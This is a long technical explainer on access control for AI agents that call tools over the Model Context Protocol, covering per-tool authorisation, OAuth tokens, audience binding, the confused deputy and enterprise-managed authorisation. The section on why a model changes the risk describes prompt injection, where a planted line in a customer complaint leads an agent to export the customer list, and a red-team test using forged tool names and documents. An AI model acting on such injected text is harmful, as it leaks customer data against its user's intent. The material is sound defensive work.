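# Access control for AI agents: system-level access and per-tool authorisation

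## Two decisions: may the agent connect, and may this call run?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, including which tools to call, to carry out a task. A tool is a named function with typed arguments, such as one that reads an order or issues a refund. The agent calls a tool by asking a program, the tool server, to run it. An organisation can limit an agent's use of tools at two levels. System-level access control determines whether the agent may reach a given model or tool server at all. In per-tool authorisation, the tool server decides for each call whether this caller may run this tool with these arguments now.

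The system-level decision determines only whether an agent can connect to a server. Once connected, the agent can call any function there, with any arguments the function accepts, unless another check stops it.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol introduced in late 2024 that lets AI applications list and call the tools that servers offer. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP's security, traces the protocol to the difficulty of connecting M models to N data sources, which required developers to write up to M × N custom connectors. A shared protocol lets each side implement one interface instead. When the project announced its July 2026 revision, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), though a single team's automated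 builds can account for a great many of those.

In an invented example, a company's support staff use an agent that connects to a customer-records server with twelve tools. The agent needs only `get_customer`, `get_order` and `create_refund` for its job. The other nine tools include `export_customers` and `delete_customer`. The company also sets refund limits of 200 dollars for the agent, 500 for an employee named Alice and zero for an employee named Bob. When someone makes a refund through the agent, the amount must be within both the agent's limit and that person's.

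### The path of a tool call

Alice types that a customer's kettle arrived broken and asks for a $120 refund on order 1182. Her application, which MCP calls the host, holds the conversation, sends it to the model, and creates a separate client for each tool server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host controls which connections its clients may open and enforces the consent rules. The full conversation stays with the host, and a server should receive only the context it needs. The customer-records server therefore receives the refund request without the conversation that led to it, and has to decide whether to allow the request based on who sent it and what it contains.

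The client begins by sending the server a `tools/list` request. The server answers with a list giving each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema of the arguments it takes. The host passes the list to the model together with Alice's message. Tools in the Model Context Protocol specification are "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on the strength of what it has read. The model has no line to the server, however. It produces output that names a tool and fills in the arguments, the host parses that output, and the client turns it into a `tools/call` request. In the format that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out, and leaving aside some required metadata, Alice's refund would look like this:

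```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_refund",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "1182", "amount": 120 }
  }
}
```

The server runs the function, which contacts the system that carries out the action, here a payment service. The server then returns the result to the host, which adds it to what the model reads before choosing its next step. One sentence from Alice may well produce three calls: `get_order` to find the kettle, `get_customer` to find the account, then `create_refund`.

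"Connect" is a slightly loose word here. In the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, the maintainers removed the opening handshake and the session, so each request now carries its own version number and client details, and any copy of the server can answer it. An agent has access to a protected server as long as it can present a credential the server will accept, and it presents that credential with every request.

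Several programs along this path can refuse a request, and the information available to them differs. The table includes a gateway, a server that some organisations place between agents and models or tools to forward, change or refuse requests.

| Point on the path | What a check there can use | Decision it can make |
|---|---|---|
| Link from host to model | Identity of the agent, name of the model | System-level: may this agent use this model? |
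| Host application | The user, the conversation, the list of approved servers | System-level: which servers may its clients contact? It can also ask the user to confirm a call |
| Service that issues credentials | The user, the client, the server requested | System-level: may this client have a credential for this server? |
| Gateway | The credential, the tool's name, the arguments if it reads the message body | System-level, and some rules about individual calls |
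| Tool server | The verified caller, the tool, every argument, the records themselves | Per-tool authorisation |
| System behind the tool server | Whatever identity the tool server presents, and the operation | Its own permissions for that identity |

Salesforce's *Best Practices* describes an example of the last row, a hosted MCP server on which every tool call runs with the permissions of the user who authorised the connection, down to the individual fields that user may see. If the invented company's payment service worked that way, it would refuse Bob. But it would let Alice refund 500 dollars through the agent, because it would apply her permissions and have no record of the agent's lower limit.

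### Identity, permission and tokens

Authentication and authorisation are different operations, and agent deployments often have more authentication than authorisation. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder whose vocabulary is still in use, defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is the entity that holds permissions, and is therefore the unit of accountability. The refund request above has two principals behind it, Alice and the agent, which is partly why it is awkward.

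*Authorization for MCP Servers*, from the developers of the authorisation software OpenFGA, begins by pointing out that without authorisation any authenticated user can invoke any tool. In its example of a server with four tools, Anne, an administrator, and Beth, a content editor, may call all four. Carl, who belongs to no group, may call only the one that returns the date and time, and the server leaves the other three off the list it sends him. Permission to call a tool can still leave open what the tool should do for that caller. Anne and Beth may both call `get_documents`, but only Anne gets private documents back.

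The short list of tools that Carl receives is useful because a model is unlikely to try a tool it has never seen. But it is a weak barrier, because a client can send any string as the tool's name in `tools/call`. The server therefore has to check again when the call arrives.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses OAuth for credentials. OAuth is a family of standards that lets a user give a program limited access to a service without sharing a password. In the MCP authorisation specification, the tool server is an OAuth resource server, which means it holds protected resources and accepts tokens for access to them. The MCP client requests access on behalf of a user. An authorisation server, which may run alongside the tool server or separately, interacts with the user where necessary and issues the tokens.

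An access token is a credential that the client sends to show what access it has. MCP clients must attach it to every HTTP request. Anyone who has the token can use it, so a stolen token works until it expires or someone revokes it.

A scope is a label in a token that names a kind of access, such as `orders:read`. The customer-records server might require `orders:read` for `get_order` and `refunds:create` for `create_refund`. Scopes are coarse, so `refunds:create` covers a refund of 5,000 dollars as well as one of 5 dollars. The specification allows a server to work out the required scopes from a request's arguments, but a server that does so is already deciding call by call. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists treating a token's scopes as sufficient, with no authorisation logic on the server, as a common mistake.

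The authorisation server issues a token for a particular server, called the token's audience, and no other server should accept it. If the payroll server checks the audience, it will reject a token issued for the customer records server. MCP requires this check of servers that use its authorisation scheme.

HTTP uses different status codes for identity and permission failures. A server returns 401 if the token is invalid or expired. It should return 403, with the error `insufficient_scope`, if the token is valid but lacks the necessary scope.

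An MCP implementation may omit authorisation entirely, and the specification directs servers that communicate over a local process's standard input and output to take credentials from their environment instead. The tools specification requires servers to "implement proper access controls" but does not define "proper". An auditor therefore cannot tell from a server's use of MCP whether anyone has made either decision.

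### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of these, least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error, reduces the ways privileged programs can interfere with one another, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege.

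Their example of the principle was the military rule of "need-to-know", but an airline example from earlier in the tutorial fits AI agents more closely. It shows that people who share one computer system may need different authority. A reservation agent may make reservations, and may cancel them for people whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list for the flights they are responsible for. The airline might withhold that list from reservation agents so that, for instance, a police request for it goes to the right level of management. Both may use the reservation system, and the restrictions concern which operations they may perform and on which records. Requiring a name for a cancellation is an argument-level rule, meaning that it depends on the values passed in a call.

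Complete mediation is the principle that the system must check every access to every object for authority. It applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal operation, and it requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by storing the result of an earlier check, because the stored result must be updated whenever someone's authority changes. A token is one such stored result. If Alice moves to another department at noon, a token issued at nine o'clock that lists her old permissions is out of date, but a server that relies on the token alone will keep accepting it until it expires.

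Least privilege determines how much access the company should grant, and complete mediation requires checking each action against that grant. Checking a token's audience does this only for the server as a whole, not for individual tools. Saltzer and Schroeder compared uniform protection to a vault of diamonds where anyone with the combination can take any of the stones, which is reasonable if everyone who needs one diamond may have them all. Saltzer and Schroeder also presented the principles as warnings, so a violation is a reason to examine a design more closely and may turn out to be harmless. It might be harmless on a server with twelve read-only tools over public data, but not on a server with `delete_customer`.

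### The confused deputy

A program can hold exactly the permissions its job requires and still use them for the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, and its operators had given it permission to write files there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

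Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The routine that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when the operators added the licence. He traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and no way to indicate which it was using for a particular write. A confused deputy is a program tricked in this way into using its own permissions for someone who lacks them.

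Tymshare's engineers added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but they soon had applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove their holder may access the object they name. A user who wants output in a file gives the compiler a ticket for that file, and a user with no right to the billing records has no ticket for them to give.

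MCP passes tool names, order numbers and customer numbers as plain text rather than as capabilities. The Model Context Protocol specification calls an identifier that a server hands out for later calls, such as a shopping basket number, "a name, not a capability" and recommends that the server validate the caller's authorisation against it on every call. MCP therefore relies on the server's own checks for the protection that Hardy wanted the ticket to provide.

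In the invented company, the customer-records server is a deputy. Suppose it holds a single credential at the payment service that allows refunds of any size on any order. When Bob asks the agent for a 50-dollar refund, the server uses that credential without checking who made the request, and the payment service issues the refund. The refund function has worked exactly as its developer intended. The agent is also a deputy, working for Alice in one conversation and for Bob in the next.

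The Model Context Protocol (MCP) security guidance uses "confused deputy" for a narrower problem, in which an MCP server relays requests to an outside service using the same client identity for all its users. Once a user has consented, a cookie in their browser may cause the outside service to skip its consent screen the next time, and an attacker can exploit that to obtain access the user never approved. This still fits Hardy's pattern, because a standing approval works for someone who was not party to it.

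### Why a model in the loop changes the risk

Tymshare's user had to type in the name of the billing file, but someone can attack an agent without being its user. Prompt injection is text in material a model reads that steers it to act against its user's intent. Gaire and colleagues list documents, emails and tool outputs among the places where attackers put it. A complaint about the broken kettle could include a line asking the support company's AI to export the customer list. When `get_customer` returns that complaint as part of the account history, the model reads the line along with everything else and may act on it. The survey catalogues routes of attack, and how often each one succeeds against a particular model has to be tested separately.

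Ordinary software has unneeded permissions too, but they often go unused for years because developers wrote its calls in advance and none of those calls uses them. They matter only if something goes wrong in the code. Gaire and colleagues note that a developer determines the sequence of requests to a conventional web interface, whereas in MCP the model determines it from context. The support agent could therefore call `export_customers` even though no developer planned that call. Text from a stranger may lead the agent to use any permission it holds, so least privilege directly limits what an attacker can get.

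A call can do harm without an attacker. Gaire and colleagues also describe a model that invents a tool's parameters and so sends sensitive data to a public log. The server does not receive the conversation, so a mistaken call, an injected call and a call that Alice wanted can be identical from its side. It can enforce a limit on the amount in all three cases.

One response is to have a person approve each call. The MCP tools specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool invocation. Gaire and colleagues report that such approval is often the only defence. It can stop an injected export if Alice reads the approval prompt carefully, but it does not protect against Bob, because he is the person the agent would ask.

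### What a server-level grant leaves open

Suppose the invented company makes only the system-level decision. Its security team approves the customer-records server for the support agent, the authorisation server issues tokens for it, and the customer-records server accepts any token with the right audience. This limits which systems the agent can use. If injected text causes the agent to try to look up salaries, the attempt fails because the agent has no token that the payroll server will accept.

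The agent can call nine tools on the customer-records server that it doesn't need. An injected call to `export_customers` passes every check because it comes from an approved agent, with a valid token, to an approved server. The grant also doesn't limit refund amounts, so the agent can refund 4,000 dollars as easily as 40. Unless the token identifies the employee, the server can't distinguish a request made on Bob's behalf from one made on Alice's. Even if the token does identify the employee, the server still needs a rule that uses that identity.

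The company could try to fix this with system-level controls alone. Barring Bob from the agent would stop his refunds, but he would also lose the order look-ups he needs to answer customers. It would be better to move the three useful tools to their own servers, with `create_refund` on a server that only Alice's sessions may reach. That removes the nine tools and stops Bob from issuing refunds, and for a small set of tools it may be the simplest solution. It doesn't enforce the 200-dollar limit, because the refund amount appears only in the arguments of the call, and whatever enforces the limit has to read them.

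## Deciding which models and tool servers an agent may reach

Administrators usually grant an agent access to models and to tool servers through different software, and limiting access to one does little to limit access to the other.

### Access to models

When a company decides which models an agent may call, it also decides how much it will pay, which organisation will process the agent's conversations and in what region, and which model version will choose the tool calls. If the agent calls a model by a general name that the provider can point at a newer release, the agent's behaviour may change without the company changing anything, and the company's earlier tests will have been run on a different version. Naming an exact version avoids this until the provider retires that version.

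Cloud providers enforce these choices with their ordinary permission systems. In Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for calling models from several developers, an administrator attaches a policy to the identity under which the agent's application runs. This one allows calls to one model in one region:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "bedrock:InvokeModel",
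    "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock:us-east-1::foundation-model/MODEL-ID"
  }]
}
```

Amazon's cloud denies any request that no policy allows, so if this is the only policy, a request for a different model fails. Streamed responses come under a separate action, `bedrock:InvokeModelWithResponseStream`, so an administrator who grants broad access and then tries to block a model by denying only `bedrock:InvokeModel` leaves streaming open. Bedrock can also spread requests over several regions through a cross-region inference profile, so a company that must keep customer data in one place needs to check which regions the profile includes.

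The policy applies to the application's identity. If the application serves both Alice and Bob under one identity, Bedrock cannot tell them apart.

A model gateway applies similar rules across several providers. The company keeps its provider keys at the gateway and gives each agent a key that works only there. When a request arrives, the gateway checks whether the model's name is on the agent's list and whether the agent has budget left, then forwards or refuses the request. A developer with a provider key in a configuration file can bypass the gateway, so the company has to withdraw such keys and, where it can, block direct traffic to the providers.

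These controls don't limit what happens to the model's output. Suppose the application sends the model a list of tools and the model's reply names `export_customers`. Bedrock allows the request because the application has permission to call that model. The host then contacts the customer-records server with a different credential, and that connection doesn't pass through Bedrock or the model gateway. A model gateway that reads requests could remove the descriptions of tools the agent doesn't need, but it couldn't stop the host from calling those tools.

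However, permission to call a model may also give an agent access to tools, because some model providers run certain tools, such as web search or a connector to remote MCP servers, on their own servers and return the results with the model's reply. The company can prevent this by turning those tools off or by having its gateway reject model requests that include them.

A tool call gives the customer-records server the client's name and version but doesn't identify the model that generated the call. So if the company trusts only one model version to issue refunds, it has to enforce that restriction in the host.

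### When a tool server asks for a model call

MCP also has a feature called sampling, which lets a tool server use the agent's model. The server requests a completion from the client, and the client calls the model with its own access and returns the text. A customer-records server could use this to summarise a long complaint without an account at any model provider. The company's permission to call the model then also covers prompts written by the tool server.

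The maintainers deprecated sampling in the July 2026 revision. In the proposal, *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, Van Gent (2026) called sampling the most security-sensitive of the three features because attackers can use it for prompt injection and to take data out. His practical reasons were that a correct client needs human approval, logic for choosing a model and support for loops of tool calls, and that few clients had implemented sampling since it appeared in November 2024.

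Deprecation doesn't switch sampling off. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), sampling can't be dropped before the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, and the maintainers may keep it longer. Under the July revision, a server can no longer start a sampling request on its own initiative (Model Context Protocol, 2026, list of changes). Instead, it answers a tool call with a result marked `input_required`, which contains the request for a model call, and the client sends the original call again with the model's answer attached. A company that wants to block or log sampling therefore has to inspect the results of tool calls.

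Van Gent recommends that servers call a model provider directly when they need a model. This keeps them from using the company's model budget, but the company no longer controls the call. If an outside vendor runs the server, customer data that the agent passes to a tool may go on to a model provider the company never approved, and the company's gateway will have no record of it. The company should ask the vendor about this before approving the server.

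### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

The simplest system-level control for tool servers is a list in the host application of the servers its clients may contact. The list doesn't specify which employees may use each server. In standard MCP authorisation, employees decide that themselves through a consent screen for each server. The security team then has no central record of access, someone may connect a personal account to a work tool, and when an employee leaves, administrators have to remove access one service at a time.

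*Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows* (Parecki, 2025) proposed giving the decision to the company's identity provider, the service that signs in its users and manages their groups and roles. The result is Enterprise-Managed Authorization (EMA), an optional extension to MCP that has been stable since June 2026. EMA depends on a credential called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG). This is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed set of statements in JSON, in which the identity provider states that a particular client may act for a particular user at a particular authorisation server.

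The identity provider and the tool server's authorisation server must already recognise the client, and the authorisation server must trust the identity provider. An administrator must also have granted the client permission to act for users there, with a given set of scopes. Anthropic, whose Claude applications support EMA, warns server operators that a client can't register itself dynamically, because the identity provider writes a fixed client identifier into every assertion.

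With that in place, Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes a flow that would go like this for Alice:

1. Alice signs in to the support application through the company's identity provider. The application receives an identity assertion, typically an OpenID Connect ID token, and stores it.
2. The application sends the assertion back to the identity provider and asks for an ID-JAG addressed to the customer-records authorisation server. The identity provider evaluates the company's policy. If Alice isn't allowed to use the server, the application gets an error and the process ends there.
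3. The application presents the ID-JAG to the customer-records authorisation server, which validates it and returns an access token.
4. The application sends its tool calls to the customer-records server with that access token.

Alice sees only the sign-in. The ID-JAG from the second step might contain the following, in the format that Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, define:

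```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "alice-4417",
  "aud": "https://auth.records.example",
  "client_id": "support-agent",
  "resource": "https://mcp.records.example",
  "scope": "orders:read refunds:create",
  "jti": "7c1e90",
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791363900
}
```

The audience (`aud`) of an ID-JAG is the authorisation server. The optional `resource` field identifies the tool server, and `scope` is also optional. The tool server accepts only access tokens from its own authorisation server, so an ID-JAG cannot be used there.

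### Who decides what

The identity provider decides whether the support application may act for Alice at this authorisation server, and for which resources and scopes. It can use her groups, her role and conditions on how she signed in, and it may grant less than the application requested. It decides before the agent has chosen any tool call. SecureAuth, an identity vendor, objects that companies have been treating this decision as control over the agent when it covers only the connection. SecureAuth has an interest in making this argument, but the flow supports the objection, since the identity provider has no part in the fourth step.

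Parecki and colleagues allow the tool server's authorisation server to refuse a valid ID-JAG, grant fewer scopes than the ID-JAG lists, and choose what token to issue. Atlassian, a maker of workplace software that accepts ID-JAGs for its MCP server, describes the checks it makes first. The signature must come from an identity provider that the customer's administrator has configured, and the token must be of the right type, unexpired and addressed to Atlassian. The client presenting the token must be the one named in it. Atlassian also has to match the user to one of its own accounts, which proved difficult because identity providers may identify the same person by an email address, an internal number or something else. After these checks, Atlassian may still narrow the scopes or find that the user has no right to the resource.

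When one authorisation server serves many companies, Anthropic tells the operator to keep a separate list of trusted identity providers for each customer and to reject an assertion from any other issuer, even if its signature is valid. If the operator pooled the lists, the server could accept assertions from one customer's identity provider about another customer's employees.

Either decision can be made without identifying the agent. The ID-JAG names an OAuth client, and one application might run a support agent, a billing agent and a research agent under the same client identifier. The draft has an optional field for the party acting on the user's behalf, but Parecki and colleagues leave its processing to later specifications. For now, a company that wants its identity provider to treat those three agents differently should register each as a separate client.

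### Revoking access

When access is revoked at the identity provider, the provider stops issuing new credentials at once, but access tokens already in use last until they expire, according to C1, another vendor. Full revocation can therefore take as long as the credentials' remaining lifetimes. The draft by Parecki and colleagues gives examples of these lifetimes but sets no limits. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes revocation at the identity provider as taking effect immediately across all clients, which is true only of new grants.

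| Credential | Issued by | Presented to | Lifetime in the draft's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity assertion | Identity provider | Identity provider | 1 hour |
| ID-JAG | Identity provider | Server's authorisation server | 5 minutes |
| Access token | Server's authorisation server | Tool server | 24 hours |

Suppose an administrator removes Alice from the support group at 9:00. If the application obtained an ID-JAG just before then, it could exchange the ID-JAG for an access token until almost 9:05, and that token could work until almost 9:05 the next morning. If access tokens lasted one hour, the token would expire shortly after 10:00.

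Shorter token lifetimes inconvenience users very little. Anthropic explains that Claude holds a long-lived refresh token from the identity provider and uses it to get a new assertion whenever it needs one, so users don't have to sign in again each time an hour-long access token expires. Each renewal goes through the identity provider, which can refuse it. Parecki and colleagues advise that the server's authorisation server should not issue its own refresh token. This is good advice, because a client that held one could keep renewing its access without going through the identity provider.

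One hour may still be too long if the company has just dismissed the employee. The operator of the tool server would then have to cancel the access token directly or make the server check the employee's current status on each call.

### Servers outside the scheme

EMA makes approved servers easy to reach but doesn't by itself block access to others. In Parecki and colleagues' example of an agent using outside tools, the agent falls back to the ordinary consent screen if a server doesn't support ID-JAG. A server that requires no authentication doesn't request a token, so EMA doesn't apply to it, as Anthropic notes. EMA also doesn't apply to a server that an employee runs as a local process on a laptop with credentials from its environment. To enforce limits on access, a company still needs the approved list in the host and needs to turn off individual consent at the servers it manages through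 EMA.

The other practical limit is that the extension works only when the identity provider, the client and the server's authorisation server can all complete the exchange with one another. The Model Context Protocol project has set up an interest group to collect reports of where they fail to. When the project launched the extension, it named Okta as the first supported identity provider, Claude and Visual Studio Code as clients, and seven server vendors, including Atlassian, Figma and Linear, and said more would follow. Slack now documents the exchange for its own server in *Enterprise-managed authorization*. In *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak*, Tabata and Obuchi (2026) reported in September that support in Keycloak, an open-source identity provider, was experimental and that the Keycloak project advised against using it in production. The extension is stable,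 but it relies on the ID-JAG format, whose specification is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force and may change.

### Attested admission of servers

EMA does not settle whether a server should receive the company's data. A web certificate proves that the client reached the intended address, and OAuth establishes that the user may use the server. In *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, Metere (2026) argues that a host should also verify that the organisation has authorised the server to provide tools, and for what level of data sensitivity. His company, Enclawed, ships the software he describes. The work began when the company wanted its agent to use Google's Gmail server without giving the agent every tool there.

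In his design, the server publishes a short signed document at a fixed address. The document states who runs the server and the sensitivity level it is cleared for, on an ordered scale such as public, internal, confidential and restricted. The host has its own list of trusted signing keys, with the levels that each key may vouch for. Before making any tool call, it checks that

- the signing key is on its list, hasn't expired and may vouch for the stated level;
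- the signature matches the document;
- the stated level is at least as high as the call requires;
- the server's address is among those in the document, if the document lists any.

If any check fails, the host refuses the connection in strict mode, but in permissive mode it reports a warning and may proceed. An auditor who finds the software installed therefore still has to check which mode is on.

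Metere treats admitting a server as a separate decision from authorising its tools. For each server, the host keeps a closed list of permitted tools and refuses calls to any other tool before sending anything over the network, even if the server advertises that tool in `tools/list`. Gmail's list, for example, includes `search_threads` and `create_draft` but not `delete_everything`, so the host would refuse an injected request for that tool.

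The Gmail case relies on that list more than on the signed document. Google doesn't publish an Enclawed document, so Enclawed's connector skips the check and treats its own signed package as the approval. The format is a proposal outside the MCP specification, and until server operators adopt it, most hosts using it would also lack a signed document to check.

Metere tested the design by trying to get past it. In the largest test, a small language model generated 27,025 distinct variants of tool names, with added spaces, lookalike letters and chained commands, along with 14,378 distinct forged documents. The host refused all of them and sent nothing to a server. The size of the test adds little, because the host compares each name with its list exactly and should refuse every wrong name for the same reason, and a model without the signing key can't be expected to produce a valid signature.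 Such tests can still catch programming errors. An earlier, smaller set showed that a valid document could be used to approve a server at a different address, which Metere fixed. He didn't test whether an agent could do harm with the tools it was allowed to use, and his design doesn't aim to prevent that.

He acknowledges other gaps. The sensitivity level applies to a whole server, so a harmless search tool and a tool that sends mail have the same clearance. There is no way to revoke a single document before its signing key expires. A server that passes the checks may later change what a tool does without changing the tool's name. Because the tool list belongs to the host, it restricts only that host, and another client with a valid token could call any tool the server accepts.

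### Splitting a server by privilege

Moving the support agent's three tools away from the other nine gives the company some of the effect of a tool list through server-level control alone. Staff often need to read much more than they need to write, so a natural division is between a read-only server and a server that makes changes. The invented company could divide its twelve tools this way:

| Server | Tools | Who may connect through the agent |
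|---|---|---|
| `records-read` | `get_customer`, `get_order` | Support staff, including Alice and Bob |
| `refunds-write` | `create_refund` | Refund staff, including Alice |
| `records-admin` | The other nine | Nobody |

The identity provider can enforce the last column with its existing groups, so the company doesn't need to write a rule for each tool. An auditor can verify much of this from the identity provider's settings and the list of tools on each server.

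The token exchange has to preserve this division. Parecki and colleagues allow one authorisation server to serve several tool servers, using the `resource` field to distinguish them. But Anthropic reports that some identity providers can't pass that field through, and advises authorisation servers to accept requests without it. If the company's provider is one of these, an ID-JAG for Bob might show only that he may use the shared authorisation server. Separate scopes for reading and refunding would preserve the distinction, as would a separate authorisation server for each tool server. The Agentic AI Foundation gives an example that uses scopes, in which a gateway is configured to request only `todos.read` when it exchanges tokens for a to-do list server.

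It also has to apply to the systems behind the servers. If `records-read` logs in to the customer database with an account that can write, a fault in one of its two tools could still change records, so that account should be read-only as well.

Splitting works for distinctions that the company can draw before the agent acts, such as which employee is signed in and which group of tools the job needs. But the decision to grant access can't depend on a refund amount that the model chooses later. Alice's application might get its token for `refunds-write` at 9:00, and the model might choose to refund 4,000 dollars at 9:40. Similarly, if the company used server-level control alone, it would need a separate server for every order to let the agent refund only the order that the customer is complaining about.

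## Issuing tokens that name the right user, server and tools

To apply the company's refund limits, the customer-records server needs the refund amount and the identities of the agent and the employee. The amount is in the call's arguments, but the server has to get the identities from the access token.

MCP doesn't fix a format for access tokens. Many authorisation servers issue JSON Web Tokens, which a tool server can verify with the issuer's public key. Others issue random strings, and the tool server has to ask the authorisation server what each one stands for. If the company uses JSON Web Tokens, the one that Alice's application holds might contain this:

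```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.records.example",
  "aud": "https://mcp.records.example",
  "sub": "alice-4417",
  "client_id": "support-agent",
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "iat": 1791363610,
  "exp": 1791367210
}
```

| Field | What it identifies | What happens if the server ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The authorisation server that issued the token | The server may accept tokens from an issuer the company doesn't trust |
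| `aud` | The server that should accept the token | A token for any other server works here too |
| `sub` | The user | Bob's calls look the same as Alice's |
| `client_id` | The application | The server can't apply the agent's 200-dollar limit |
| `scope` | The kinds of access granted | Every tool is open to every token |
| `exp` | The expiry time | A stolen token works indefinitely |

The server should take the employee's identity only from the token. If `create_refund` had an `employee` argument, the model would fill it in, and Bob could ask the agent to enter Alice's name. The Model Context Protocol security guidance likewise recommends that when a server issues identifiers for later calls, it store them under the user ID from the verified token.

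The `client_id` field can be weaker evidence of identity than `sub`. Alice proves who she is when she signs in, but a desktop application can't store a secret securely, and the guidance describes how another program on the same machine can impersonate it. An application on the company's own servers can prove its identity with a private key, so the company has better grounds for attaching a refund limit to it.

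### Acting as itself or for a user

OAuth's client credentials grant lets an application request a token with its own credential and no user involved. It suits work that no employee started, such as a nightly search for orders that never shipped. The token identifies only the agent, so the server can apply only the agent's own limits.

If the support agent worked this way, Bob could issue refunds of up to 200 dollars. The application could add his name to each request, but the server would then rely on the application to report it correctly.

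When the agent acts on a user's behalf, the user signs in and the authorisation server issues a token that identifies both the user and the application. The server that receives the token can then apply both the agent's limits and the user's.

If a token named only Alice, the server could not apply the agent's limit, and its log would record only her.

Even a token that names both parties doesn't show whether the user wanted a particular call. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026), by an architect at the identity vendor WSO2, describes the token as the user's authority on loan to the agent. It points out that OAuth captures consent once, when the user grants access, but hundreds of calls later the agent may make one that the user never pictured. The `sub` field shows that the agent was working under Alice's grant, but not that she wanted this refund.

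### One token, one server

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a client can get a token for an HTTP server it has never contacted, if that server uses MCP's optional authorisation scheme. The client sends a request without a token and gets a 401 reply containing the address of a metadata document, which lists the authorisation servers that the tool server trusts. The client picks one, identifies itself there, and opens Alice's browser so she can sign in and approve the access. It then receives a short-lived code, which it exchanges for an access token.

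The client must state which tool server the token is for, both when it sends Alice to sign in and when it exchanges the code. It does this with the `resource` parameter:

```text
resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmcp.records.example
```

The authorisation server uses the `resource` value to set the token's audience. MCP clients must send this parameter even though some authorisation servers don't support it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the tool server must reject a token that doesn't name it in the audience, unless it can verify in some other way that it is the intended recipient. An operator whose authorisation server ignores `resource` therefore can't just switch off the check, but could, for instance, set up a separate authorisation server for each tool server.

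Suppose Alice also connects to a parcel-tracking server that accepts tokens from the same authorisation server and has a dishonest operator. Her client sends the parcel-tracking server a token with every request. The operator can try that token on the customer-records server, which will accept it if it doesn't check the audience. Dissanayaka calls this audience confusion and says it happens by default when nobody binds tokens to an audience.

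Audience binding doesn't help if someone steals the token from the customer-records server's own logs, since that token has the right audience. The main protection in that case is a short token lifetime.

A tool server also mustn't forward the token it receives to the system behind it. The Model Context Protocol guidance calls this token passthrough and bans it for several reasons. Clients can get around the limits that a customer-records server enforces on its callers if they can use tokens for the payment service through it. The customer-records server may be unable to read a token from another issuer, so it can't tell its clients apart. The payment service's log may show the wrong program as the source of a request. And someone with a stolen payment token could use it through the customer-records server.

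### A separate token for the system behind the server

The customer-records server still has to call the payment service. The Model Context Protocol requires a separate token for this call, issued by the payment service's authorisation server, but does not specify how the customer-records server gets it.

The simplest way is for the server to use its own credential, as in the earlier confused-deputy example, but the payment service then has to trust the server to have checked the employee. Alternatively, the server could send each employee to the payment service to approve access and then store a token for each of them. That preserves the employees' identities, but the server then holds many valuable tokens.

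OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, published as RFC 8693 in 2020, offers a third way. A program presents one token to an authorisation server and asks for another. Suppose the company's authorisation server issues tokens for both the customer-records server and the payment service, and Alice's token already covers refunds. The customer-records server authenticates itself and sends this request, shown here with line breaks:

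```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded
Host: auth.records.example

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=ALICES-ACCESS-TOKEN
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&resource=https://api.payments.example
&scope=refunds:create
```

The authorisation server checks Alice's token, checks that the customer-records server may make this exchange, and returns a new token:

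```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.records.example",
  "aud": "https://api.payments.example",
  "sub": "alice-4417",
  "act": { "sub": "records-server" },
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "exp": 1791363910
}
```

The customer-records server sends Alice's token to the authorisation server as evidence, but the payment service receives only the new token, so this isn't passthrough. The `act` field identifies the party acting for Alice. RFC 8693 calls this delegation and distinguishes it from impersonation, in which the new token names only Alice and the payment service can't tell that another program is involved.

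The payment service can now apply Alice's 500-dollar limit or refuse Bob, but it still can't be relied on to enforce the agent's 200-dollar limit. An authorisation server can also name the support agent in the token by nesting it inside `act` as an earlier actor, but the standard requires recipients to base access decisions on the current actor, not on earlier ones. The customer-records server therefore has to enforce the agent's limit before it exchanges the token.

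Token exchange requires the authorisation server to accept the first token as evidence. If an outside company runs the payment service with its own authorisation server, the two organisations need to arrange that trust first. ID-JAGs are designed for this situation.

### Servers that authorise once

A token that names Alice is useful only if the server uses it on every call. Some servers instead authenticate to an outside service when they start, keep the credential in memory, and use it for every later caller.

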